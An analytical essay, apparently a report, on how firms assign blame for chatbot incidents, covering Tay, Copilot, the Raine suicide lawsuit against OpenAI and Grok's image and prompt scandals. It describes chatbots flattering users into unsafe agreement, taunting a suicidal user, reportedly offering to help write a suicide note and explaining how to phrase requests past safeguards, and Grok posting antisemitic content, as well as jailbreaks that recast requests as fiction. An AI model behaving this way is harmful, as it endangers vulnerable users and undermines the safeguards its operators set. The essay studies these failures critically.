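# How Companies Assign Blame for Chatbot Incidents, and What That Does to Learning

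## What goes wrong in a chatbot incident, and who can be blamed?

A chatbot incident is an event in which a chatbot harms someone or embarrasses the organisation that runs it. The chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, insult a customer, invent a refund policy or encourage someone's delusion. Once the press or a court takes an interest, the company usually explains what went wrong. It may blame users who abused the software, a faulty update, a supplier or its own poor judgement. Such an explanation is an attribution, which names the cause of an incident or the party responsible for it.

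Regulators, journalists and engineers at other firms rarely see a company's internal records, so they often can learn only from its public account of what caused the failure. That account may be quite different from what the company found privately.

A chatbot usually has a developer and a deployer. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, use "developer" for the organisation that produces all or part of the system and "deployer" for the one responsible for it once it operates in the real world (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while an airline that rents a model for its help page is mainly a deployer.

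### The parts that produce an answer

Current chatbots all start from a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) explains that such models can produce fluent falsehoods because predicting words does not involve checking them against the facts.

The developer then trains the model further with reward signals. People compare answers, or a second model trained on such comparisons scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. This stage makes the model helpful and polite, but it can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's welfare. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which the scoring models rewarded sycophancy.

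The system prompt comes next. It is the set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message, covering tone, permitted topics and rules. These instructions can conflict, for instance when one line requires brevity and another requires detail, and the output then becomes erratic. Vinay observes that engineering teams often blame an unreliable model for this when the cause is the unresolved conflict in their own instructions.

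Many chatbots also search a store of company documents and give the model the relevant passages. If nobody updates the store, the model may repeat a rule that lapsed last year. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies this as an integration failure, in which the model behaves as expected from its training but the software around it is deficient. Failures from outdated documents often go unnoticed for weeks.

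Filters are separate programs that block certain questions or answers. The same paper attributes the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023 partly to the lack of a filter that checked the model's replies against company policy. The interface also matters because it determines whether the user sees a warning, a source, or a button to reach a person.

The deployer also chooses settings, such as which model to rent, how much to spend on each answer and when to hand a conversation to staff. Companies cannot assume that a chatbot will obey the rules they set. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested nine models on combinations of an organisation's own policies, including what to disclose and when to transfer a customer. The best model mishandled 15.89% of cases and the worst 49.33%. Three municipal chatbots in public use got 44 of 90 test questions wrong.

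The user's message arrives last, and the software joins it to the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the earlier conversation. The model then continues the combined text. In a long conversation, the oldest part can drop out without warning, and the chatbot then behaves as though any instructions it contained never existed.

Sometimes a chatbot fails even though no single part is broken. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on eight weeks of postmortems (written accounts of what failed, why, and what will change) from one working system built on a language model. The system's longest-lasting failures were in the connections between simple components that each worked correctly.

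### Why naming one cause is a choice

Experiments that vary the parts of a system show how several of them contribute to the same bad answer. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, ran 600 scripted medical conversations through 20 model configurations. In each conversation, a simulated user stated an unsafe belief and then pressed harder over four more messages. The models agreed with the unsafe belief 5.9% of the time at the opening question, 58.5% after the user appealed to personal experience, and 75.7% at the final demand for agreement.

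The user's pressure was clearly a cause, and so was the prompt. Adding an instruction against sycophancy cut unsafe agreement across the whole conversation from 58.0% to 43.9%. The choice of model mattered even more, with rates ranging from 67.9% for a small Gemma model to 21.9% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Newer consumer models have the same problem. In experiments by Manoranjan and colleagues, a simulated patient kept insisting on a wrong diagnosis without supplying new medical facts. When that diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

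A common test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest a related test, in which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. An insistent user, a pliable model and a weak prompt can all pass either test for the same bad answer, so neither test singles out one of them as the cause.

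People pick one cause even when an event needed several. Asked about a fire, they name the dropped match and leave out the oxygen. Lipton discusses this everyday division of necessary factors into causes and "mere conditions" in *Causation Outside the Law*. Some selection is unavoidable. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, mentions a few-paragraph story of a fatal car accident whose causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People tend to choose recent, abnormal and intentional events from such a chain. *MoCa* (2023) lists other tendencies, including a preference for actions over omissions.

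Those habits probably make people quicker to blame the user than the company for a chatbot incident. The user's message is a deliberate act just before the harm, whereas a safety test that the company never ran is an omission, perhaps a year old.

But the way someone tells the story can override these tendencies. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate causes from 0 to 100 in a fictional case. A user told an AI system to make money, and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the system an average of 80.4 and the user 42.2. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the ranking reversed, with 82 for the user and 62.2 for the system. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged. Describing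 the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, halved the user's rating in the money-making story from about 51 to 25. Bank hacking is very different from bad advice on a help page, but the result suggests that a company can shift blame by choosing which parties to mention.

### Cause, moral responsibility and legal liability

Public statements tend to blur the question of what caused the harm with the questions of who deserves blame and who must pay.

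According to Porter and colleagues, an actor is morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes psychological theories in which blame comes in degrees, so mitigating facts can reduce it while responsibility remains. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot be morally responsible because it cannot choose not to act as it does. A company that announces that "the AI made a mistake" has therefore identified a cause without saying who is morally responsible. Porter and colleagues warn that firms can hide behind the complexity of AI systems.

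The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a two-step test that English and American courts use to decide whether a defendant legally caused a harm. A court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and then whether the act was a "proximate" cause, one close enough to the harm to count. A defendant whose act was only one of several necessary causes can still be fully liable. A later human act can break the chain of causation, but as a rule only if that person acted voluntarily and with serious fault, usually on purpose or recklessly; carelessness is not enough. In a negligence case, the claimant must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it.

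A company can truthfully name a user's message as a cause and still be both blameworthy and liable. But people associate the word "cause" so strongly with blame that NHS England tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid it altogether, according to guidance cited by Porter and colleagues.

### Inside or outside, controllable or not

Research on corporate crises classifies perceived causes using two concepts from the psychologist Bernard Weiner, locus and controllability. Lee (2004), in *Audience-Oriented Approach to Crisis Communication*, defines locus as whether the cause is inside or outside the organisation, and controllability as whether the organisation could have prevented the crisis. Lee treats the two as a single scale because audiences often assume that inside causes are controllable and outside causes are not.

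For chatbots, it is better to separate where a cause lies from whether the company could control it. A company that says its model "behaved unexpectedly" is presenting an internal cause as beyond its control. Abuse by users comes from outside, but a decent filter might have stopped it. Companies have a motive to choose carefully which explanation they give. *Attribution Locus and the Timeliness of Long-lived Asset Write-downs* (2025), a study of financial reporting, cites evidence that managers blame outside circumstances for bad results more readily than they credit them for good ones.

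Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 58 American consumers a news report about a company's chatbot failure, with arguments for blaming the firm, its customers, the chatbot or the software's developer. The consumers reached no clear consensus on who was to blame.

Those four candidates correspond closely to four categories of company statement:

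- User attribution is the explanation that the person using the chatbot caused the harm, for example by misuse or manipulation. The cause lies outside the firm.
- Technical attribution is the explanation that the model, or another software part such as a prompt or an update, failed. The cause is usually inside, and how far the firm could have controlled it is often left vague.
- Vendor or employee attribution is the explanation that a supplier or a single member of staff caused the failure. An employee is formally inside the firm, but the company may present the act as a departure from its rules.
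- Decision attribution is the explanation that the company's own choices in design, testing or release caused the failure. This cause is inside and controllable.

The same events can support technical, employee or decision attribution. The category depends on what the company states, whether or not an investigation later confirms it. If a company reports that a line in its system prompt produced offensive answers, that is technical attribution. Adding that one engineer inserted the line without permission makes it employee attribution, and adding that managers released the prompt without review makes it decision attribution.

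Three further details help in judging a statement. The channel matters because blog posts, newspaper quotes and court filings serve different purposes, and a lawyer drafting a defence has liability in mind. A statement may come with no evidence, a selected excerpt, or records that an outsider could check. Many statements also mix categories, and these are coded under the main one with the other noted.

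### A worked example

Imagine a pharmacy chain that rents a language model to run a chatbot on its website. A contractor writes the system prompt, which tells the chatbot to respect whatever a customer's doctor has decided. During trials, the chatbot passes every dosage question to a human pharmacist. Before launch, the chain switches off that transfer to save staff time, and nobody tests how the chatbot responds to a customer who argues.

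One evening a customer asks a chatbot about taking two blood-pressure tablets instead of one. The chatbot advises against it. The customer, who has misremembered a phone call, insists three times that a doctor agreed. The chatbot gives way and tells the customer to double the dose, and the customer faints and ends up in hospital. In this example, the advice would have been safe if the customer had been less insistent, the model had been firmer, the instruction had been different, or a pharmacist had been on hand.

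The chain could issue any of these statements, and each would be literally true.

| Statement | Category | Locus | Control, as the chain presents it | Channel | Evidence | Mixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The customer told our assistant three times that a doctor had approved the higher dose. No doctor had." | User | Outside | Low | Press quote | Three lines of the transcript | No |
| "Under repeated pressure from the customer, our language model dropped a correct answer and gave an unsafe one." | Technical | Inside | Low | Short blog post | None | Yes, with user attribution |
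| "The contractor wrote the instruction that led the assistant to defer to the customer's account." | Vendor | Outside | Low for the chain, high for the contractor | Court filing | The contract and the text of the instruction | No |
| "We switched off the transfer to a pharmacist to save staff time, and we launched without testing how the assistant handles a customer who insists." | Decision | Inside | High | Detailed blog post | The date of the change and the test plan | No |

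A pharmacy could probably have planned for the customer's behaviour, although the press quote suggests otherwise. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of simulated emergency consultations, treats patient pressure as an inherent part of clinical practice and distinguishes it from intentional exploitation. An honest mistake about a telephone call also wouldn't normally be a serious enough fault to break the legal chain of causation. The case would be harder to decide if a prankster had spent an hour tricking the chatbot.

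In the short blog post, the phrase "our language model" places the cause inside the chain, even though another company built the model. If the chain had named that developer and blamed its product, the statement would count as vendor attribution. The court filing has the best supporting documents of the four, but they concern only who wrote the instruction and don't establish whether anyone at the chain read it before launch.

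The last statement is the most candid, but it leaves out the model's tendency to abandon a correct answer, which another pharmacy renting the same model would want to know about.

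## When do companies blame the user?

Almost every chatbot answer follows something a user typed, so a company can nearly always name the user as a cause. Microsoft, OpenAI and X have all done so in prominent cases. There is enough evidence about four such cases to compare the company's explanation with the facts, though they cannot show how often companies blame the user.

### Tay and the "coordinated attack"

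Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot aimed at young people, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was meant to learn more about language as more people chatted with it (Fortune, 2016). Within 24 hours, pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started offensive conversations with it. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist tweets of its own, and Microsoft shut it down.

In a blog post about the failure, Peter Lee, a senior executive in Microsoft's research division, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to PCWorld. But he also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse and had still made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The company took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

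Lee's account is primarily user attribution and secondarily decision attribution, because Lee describes the attack as starting the incident and the oversight as only letting it succeed. Lee also insisted that the tweets did not reflect how Microsoft had designed Tay. There is a case for reversing the two categories, since Lee accepted responsibility outright.

Nobody seriously disputes that many of the attackers wanted Tay to say vile things. How hard they had to work is less clear, because Lee did not explain the method. PCWorld reported a common belief that users asked Tay to repeat a phrase, and that Tay did so and added the phrase to its vocabulary. If so, the attack took no technical skill. It could still be called "coordinated", in the sense that many people took part on purpose, even if Tay was easy to corrupt.

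Motherboard criticised Microsoft for apparently overlooking that Twitter is often a hub for abusive language. Lee had pointed to XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, which had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay did. XiaoIce's record may explain why Microsoft was overconfident, but it was weak evidence of how strangers on an English-language public network would treat a chatbot that learned from them.

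Lee's post was more candid than many later statements, but an engineer at another company could not have learned much from it. The oversight might have been the repeat function, a missing filter, unreviewed learning from strangers or the decision to launch on Twitter, and each would need a different fix.

### Copilot and the "intentionally crafted" prompts

In February 2024 users posted disturbing replies from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described two of the conversations. In one, a Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used several more, and wrote that it did not care whether the person lived or died. In the other, Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked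 Copilot whether he should end his life. It first answered that he had a lot to live for, but then suggested that he might not be a valuable or worthy person.

Microsoft investigated and attributed the replies to a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". A spokesperson added that this was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". The company also said it had strengthened its filters.

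Fraser denied using subterfuge and said there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about the prompt, which he had posted publicly. The Reddit user did not immediately respond to reporters, so Fraser's is the only denial on record from these two conversations. Hypertext, a South African technology site, gave some reason to treat it with care. It noted that Fraser worked for Meta, which competes with Microsoft in AI, and thought he seemed to be trying to provoke Copilot over a long conversation.

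Some users were manipulating Copilot that month. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) describes a crafted prompt that made Copilot adopt a godlike persona and demand obedience. Another entry in the same OECD monitor, *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024), mentions reports of harmful replies in standard use too. Software generates the summaries in both entries, so they add little evidence beyond the underlying reports.

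Microsoft's statement claims that the users meant to trick Copilot and that ordinary users would never see such replies. The second claim does not follow from the first. The request about emojis may well have been a trap, but someone with a real sensitivity to them could send the same words. Likewise, a person in crisis could ask the question Fraser opened with, even if he was testing Copilot. A model receives only text and has no direct access to the motive behind it. If a plain question about suicide can lead to taunts when a data scientist asks it, Microsoft needed a further reason to think that a desperate person would be safe.

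Microsoft's press statement is coded as user attribution with no supporting evidence. The company did not say how many of the reported conversations it had examined or what the crafted prompts had in common. It mentioned stronger filters, which implies that the old ones were too weak, but it did not present that weakness as the cause.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He had started using it for homework and came to confide in it. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their complaint, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

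OpenAI filed its answer in San Francisco Superior Court on November 25, 2025. Its lawyers called the death a tragedy and said that a full reading of the chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Carrier Management (2025) reported. As a fallback, they argued in a sentence that Futurism published in full that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", the harm resulted in whole or in part from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

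The company supported this with several arguments:

- Adam broke the terms of use. These required a parent's permission for someone his age, prohibited use for suicide or self-harm, and barred users from bypassing safety measures, as Gizmodo summarised the filing.
- Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to the account of the filing in The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.
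- ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- Adam told ChatGPT that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. He also told it that people in his life had ignored his cries for help.

Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

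Edelson's claim has some support from inside the company. Before the suit, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut off a conversation about suicide, because users find that jarring. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* relays the explanation that ChatGPT was supposed to keep talking while pointing the person to helplines. This was a defensible choice, since a person in distress may feel rejected when the conversation stops. But it means that the same design produced both the referrals and the continued conversation. The more than 100 referrals show that the referral part of the design was working, but they are little evidence of what ChatGPT wrote in between.

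The parties also disagree on the count. The Washington Post analysed account data from the family's lawyers and found 74 warnings against suicide, according to the Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's larger number includes referrals to "trusted individuals", so the two may have counted different things. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. A reply that urges someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide, so the ratio alone does not show that ChatGPT encouraged suicide.

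Particular replies are more informative. Court records that Tuquero (2025) reviewed for the fact-checking site PolitiFact show that Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT advised him not to leave it. It also offered to help write a suicide note. If the transcripts confirm this, ChatGPT at least once steered Adam away from the people OpenAI says it was referring him to.

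Three months earlier, OpenAI had given the public a different, technical explanation. In a blog post in August, on the day the family sued, it acknowledged that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. This was a general statement that conceded nothing about Adam's case. But according to the complaint, Adam was spending around four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, so the weakness OpenAI described is an obvious candidate for a contributing cause.

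The court answer counts as user attribution, but its argument about prior risk factors fits the category poorly, because having a history of suicidal thoughts is not misuse of a product. ChatGPT may have made matters worse even if Adam was already at risk before he started using it.

Whether a company blames the user also depends partly on where it is speaking. Defence lawyers routinely list every argument that might later help, partly because of the legal doctrine of product misuse, and the words "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" show that the misuse argument is a fallback. OpenAI's engineers may see what happened quite differently. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which the company published the same day, expressed sympathy and said that the family had quoted selectively from the chats and that the filing contained "difficult facts" about Adam's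 life, but it did not accuse him of misuse.

Outsiders could not check those facts at first, because OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive material. In December 2025 the company said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest.

The case remains unresolved. On February 3, 2026, the court combined it with 11 other suits and paused all of them until a new judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that the Raines opposed this step and OpenAI supported it. Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. A central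 dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's picture and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothes, and Grok would post the altered image publicly in the same thread. Most targets were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

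In early January 2026, X's safety account warned that anyone who used or prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Musk posted much the same warning. In mid-January he added that Grok generates images only when users request them. He said that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, which the company would fix as a bug.

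These posts put most of the blame on users and a little on technical causes, without giving evidence. The previous July, xAI had instead blamed its software for a series of offensive posts by Grok.

X was right that the users were responsible. Someone who asks for a sexualised image of a real person without that person's consent does so on purpose and can easily foresee the harm. Many of these requests were probably crimes. The victims were other people, whereas in the Raine case OpenAI blamed the user who died.

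The comparison with uploading is misleading, though. A person who uploads an illegal image has already made or obtained it, and the platform only hosts it. With Grok, the user supplied a photograph and a sentence, xAI's model made the image, and Grok's account published it. X's warning did not cover the companies' decisions to offer image editing on other people's photographs, to let anyone request it in a reply, and to post the results in public.

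xAI also had notice that its image tools could do this. In August 2025 Jess Weatherbed reported in The Verge that Grok's video generator, which had a setting called "Spicy", produced a topless video of Taylor Swift without any request for nudity. That result is hard to square with Musk's later suggestion that trouble comes from hacking. In January 2026 X first limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers and then announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Whatever those measures achieved, the company evidently regarded the feature as something it could restrict.

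The coding excludes one widely quoted admission, in which a reply to a user from Grok's account stated that xAI had found "lapses in safeguards". Some news outlets reported this as the company's position, but the chatbot had generated it in response to a prompt, and a model's output is not evidence of what the company knew or believed.

### When is it fair to blame the user?

Blaming the user is most convincing when the company could not have expected the product to be used that way, the user had to work hard to get the harmful answer, nothing in the product encouraged the attempt, and no cheap safeguard would have stopped it. Applying these four tests to the cases gives the following results.

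| Case | Was the use foreseeable? | How much effort did it take? | Did the product invite it? | Was prevention cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Yes | Apparently little per person, though many joined in | Partly, since Tay learned from anyone | Probably |
| Copilot | Yes | Disputed, and it varied between prompts | It invited open conversation but not manipulation | Unclear |
| Raine | Yes, as a kind of use | Disputed | Largely | Partly |
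| Grok images | Yes | Very little | Yes | Yes |

Whether a use is foreseeable depends on how narrowly one describes it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has defended another suit, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, by saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. That may well be true of one individual. But a company designs a chatbot for a population, so the better question is whether it could expect some users to behave this way.

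By that standard, "unforeseeable use" is the weakest phrase in OpenAI's answer to the Raines. According to Tuquero, the company says it has trained its models since early 2023 to guide people who express thoughts of self-harm towards help, so it almost certainly expected such conversations. OpenAI also warned in a report from before Adam's death that users might form social relationships with the chatbot and feel less need for human contact. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people if there are 800 million weekly users. Microsoft had similar notice before the Copilot incident, because its Bing chatbot had produced long, odd and highly personal replies a year earlier.

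Foreseeability alone cannot settle who is to blame, however. Every chatbot company now knows that some people will try to break its product, so this test would almost never favour the company. The user's effort helps to separate the cases. A useful check is whether someone with no wish to break any rule might have typed the same thing. In the MedPRESS experiments, ordinary insistence, which nobody would call an attack, was often enough to get unsafe agreement.

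Companies may be tempted to treat suspicious prompts as proof that a user meant to trick the chatbot. After the Copilot incident, Microsoft's Sarah Bird said that attempts to trick chatbots were increasing. ITPro Today's *Microsoft Creates Tools to Stop Users From Tricking Chatbots* lists asking the same question several times and describing a role-play among the signs of such attempts. These signs are reasonable for a filter, where some false alarms are acceptable, but they are poor proof of intent because anxious people repeat themselves and plenty of customers enjoy role-play.

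How much effort Adam put into getting around the safeguards is in dispute. If he repeatedly disguised his purpose, as OpenAI says, then he did work around a safeguard, and that was one of the causes. But the New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT itself had told him what kind of framing would make a request acceptable, so the workaround would not have taken much effort. Fortune reported that OpenAI's systems also classed 377 of the messages as self-harm content, which means the company's own software detected the danger despite any disguise.

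Whether a company invites a use depends more on how it designs and markets the product than on its terms. OpenAI's rules prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, but the company trained ChatGPT to keep talking when a user raised the subject. It had promoted GPT-4o, the model Adam used, for its "more natural human-computer interaction", and by Tuquero's account it markets the chatbot as capable of friend-like exchanges. A teenager who treated it as a friend was using it as the company marketed it. The rule about parental permission has a similar weakness, because OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025. A ban that the product does not enforce is weak evidence that the forbidden use was abnormal.

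The burden of prevention is the hardest of the four to judge. Any fix looks obvious after a disaster, and a safeguard that helps one user may harm another. Ending every conversation about suicide could isolate people who have nobody else to talk to. Alerting the police would expose very private messages, which is the reason OpenAI gives for not referring self-harm cases to them.

Still, OpenAI had options between ending the conversation and letting it continue for months. The Raines allege in their complaint that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material but did not use the same kind of block for self-harm. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while carrying on the conversation does not interrupt harmful engagement. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, said that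 methods for predicting a user's age had proved successful as early as 2023. None of this proves that a different design would have saved Adam.

### Deliberate jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means wording a prompt so that a model breaks rules it would otherwise follow. It does cause some incidents, and companies are right to say so. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote a book on attacks against machine learning, told Davalos and Bass that a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request and then comply when the user recasts it as a scene in a story. People can rephrase a request in endless ways, so a developer cannot list every prompt to forbid. Blocking every prompt that resembles a dangerous request would also frustrate novelists, teachers and security researchers.

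Suppose a user writes a long prompt to make a shopping assistant act like a tyrant, then posts the best screenshot. If the assistant has never behaved this way for anyone else and the only harm is embarrassment, the company can fairly blame the user. Engineers would learn little about the risk to ordinary customers if the company had to accept equal blame. Copilot's godlike persona may have been close to this case. Parts of the attack on Tay were too, although Tay was a public chatbot that learned from its attackers, which gave them far more power than necessary.

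Blaming the user is harder to justify once a jailbreak becomes common knowledge. A trick that takes an expert weeks to find is hard to anticipate, but it becomes foreseeable and nearly effortless to use once thousands of people can copy it from a forum. A company that blames users for a month-old jailbreak should explain why it still works. Developers should also accept more expense and inconvenience to prevent severe harms, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, than to stop it from being rude.

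A company that believes a user tricked its chatbot can usually support that claim with evidence. It can count the user's attempts before the harmful answer, check whether the chatbot had already refused, and ask the same model a plain version of the question many times. It can then publish the results without identifying anyone. Microsoft could have done this for Copilot in 2024. If the plain version of Fraser's question had never produced a cruel reply in a thousand trials, the company's explanation would have been much easier to believe.

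## When do companies blame the software, a vendor or an employee?

When blaming users would not be believable or sufficient, a company can blame a bad update, a model error, a supplier or an employee. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI gave several of these explanations for incidents involving its chatbot Grok. Outsiders could check parts of its explanations because xAI publishes some of Grok's system prompts.

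### Grok and the lone employee

In February 2025, users of X asked Grok who spread the most misinformation there and looked at its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, replied on X that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, as Fortune (2025) reported. The employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin also said that Musk had no part in it, according to a timeline of Grok's failures by Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

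This is a clear case of a company blaming an employee. The instruction certainly existed, since users had read it and xAI removed it, but how it got there is less clear. eWeek reported that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change. The employee's previous job doesn't explain a failed or missing review. If reviewers saw the edit and let it through, the employee was not the only one at fault. If nobody had to see it, xAI allowed one person to decide what Grok would tell the public about the company's owner.

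Babuschkin did make one good point in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, where he said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do. Users caught the problem so quickly because they could read the prompts.

The next failure came on May 14, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user who tried to confirm the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer's salary got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and then posted a statement late on May 15.

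xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that "an unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks to stop employees from editing them without review.

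The statement counts as blaming an employee, although xAI only implied that the person responsible worked there. The company gave no name, role or motive and did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. Many people suspected Musk, who was promoting the same false claims about South Africa at the time. The early hour of the edit added to that suspicion, but it is poor evidence of who made the change.

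An engineer at another company could still learn more from this statement than from Babuschkin's posts. In it, xAI identified the kind of change, when it was made and which control had failed, and committed to a specific fix. But xAI did not mention that a prompt edit had already got past reviewers in February. After two such edits in three months, the weak review process was a better explanation than the character of whoever exploited it. In July, after Grok had failed again, members of Congress asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

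### The July posts and the "upstream" update

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend, the company added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok was instructed to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

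On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic tropes about Jewish surnames. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and switched off Grok's text replies. Musk and the company then offered several explanations.

| Date (2025) | Speaker | Stated cause | Category |
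|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | xAI, posting on Grok's account | None directly, but a promise to update the model "where training could be improved" | Technical, by implication |
| July 9 | Musk | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated" | Technical, with user attribution |
| Soon afterwards | Musk | "A system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok | Technical, with user attribution |
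| July 11 | xAI | An update "upstream" of the bot, independent of the language model | Technical |
| August | Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs | "A bug, plain and simple" | Technical |

The July 11 account is by far the most detailed. According to xAI (2025), a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 added eleven "deprecated" (retired) instructions to the bot's input and was live for 16 hours. Engineers then ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see whether the bad behaviour stopped, and singled out three lines. These told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hateful posts, Grok therefore produced more hateful posts.

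That explanation is useful because it gives a mechanism, and another company could act on it immediately by not telling a public bot to match the tone of strangers. It also has some outside support. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger TheZvi knew of no reports of the separate, private version of Grok going wrong in this way, which is consistent with a fault in the software that connected the model to X.

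However, outsiders could not verify the central claim. xAI had started publishing its prompts in May so that the public could review every change, but Willison found that the "tell it like it is" line, which the company now blamed, did not appear anywhere in their published history. xAI did not publish the results of its ablations either.

The timing is a bigger problem. On July 6, the day before the update, TechCrunch reported an exchange in which Grok claimed that Jewish executives dominate the Hollywood studios and agreed that this influenced films with "subversive" themes. Those replies were milder than praise for Hitler, but a fault that began at 11 p.m. on July 7 cannot explain them.

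xAI's account also leaves out the weekend's edits to the published prompt, which the company had made on purpose. Nor is it clear how long ago the "deprecated" lines had been retired. One of them told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and a July report by Fortune (2025) describes a very similar instruction in the published prompt only two months earlier. Finally, xAI said that it tests the bot and its prompt against the range of people who use X before each release. It did not say whether anyone had run those tests on this update.

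### Was Grok "too compliant"?

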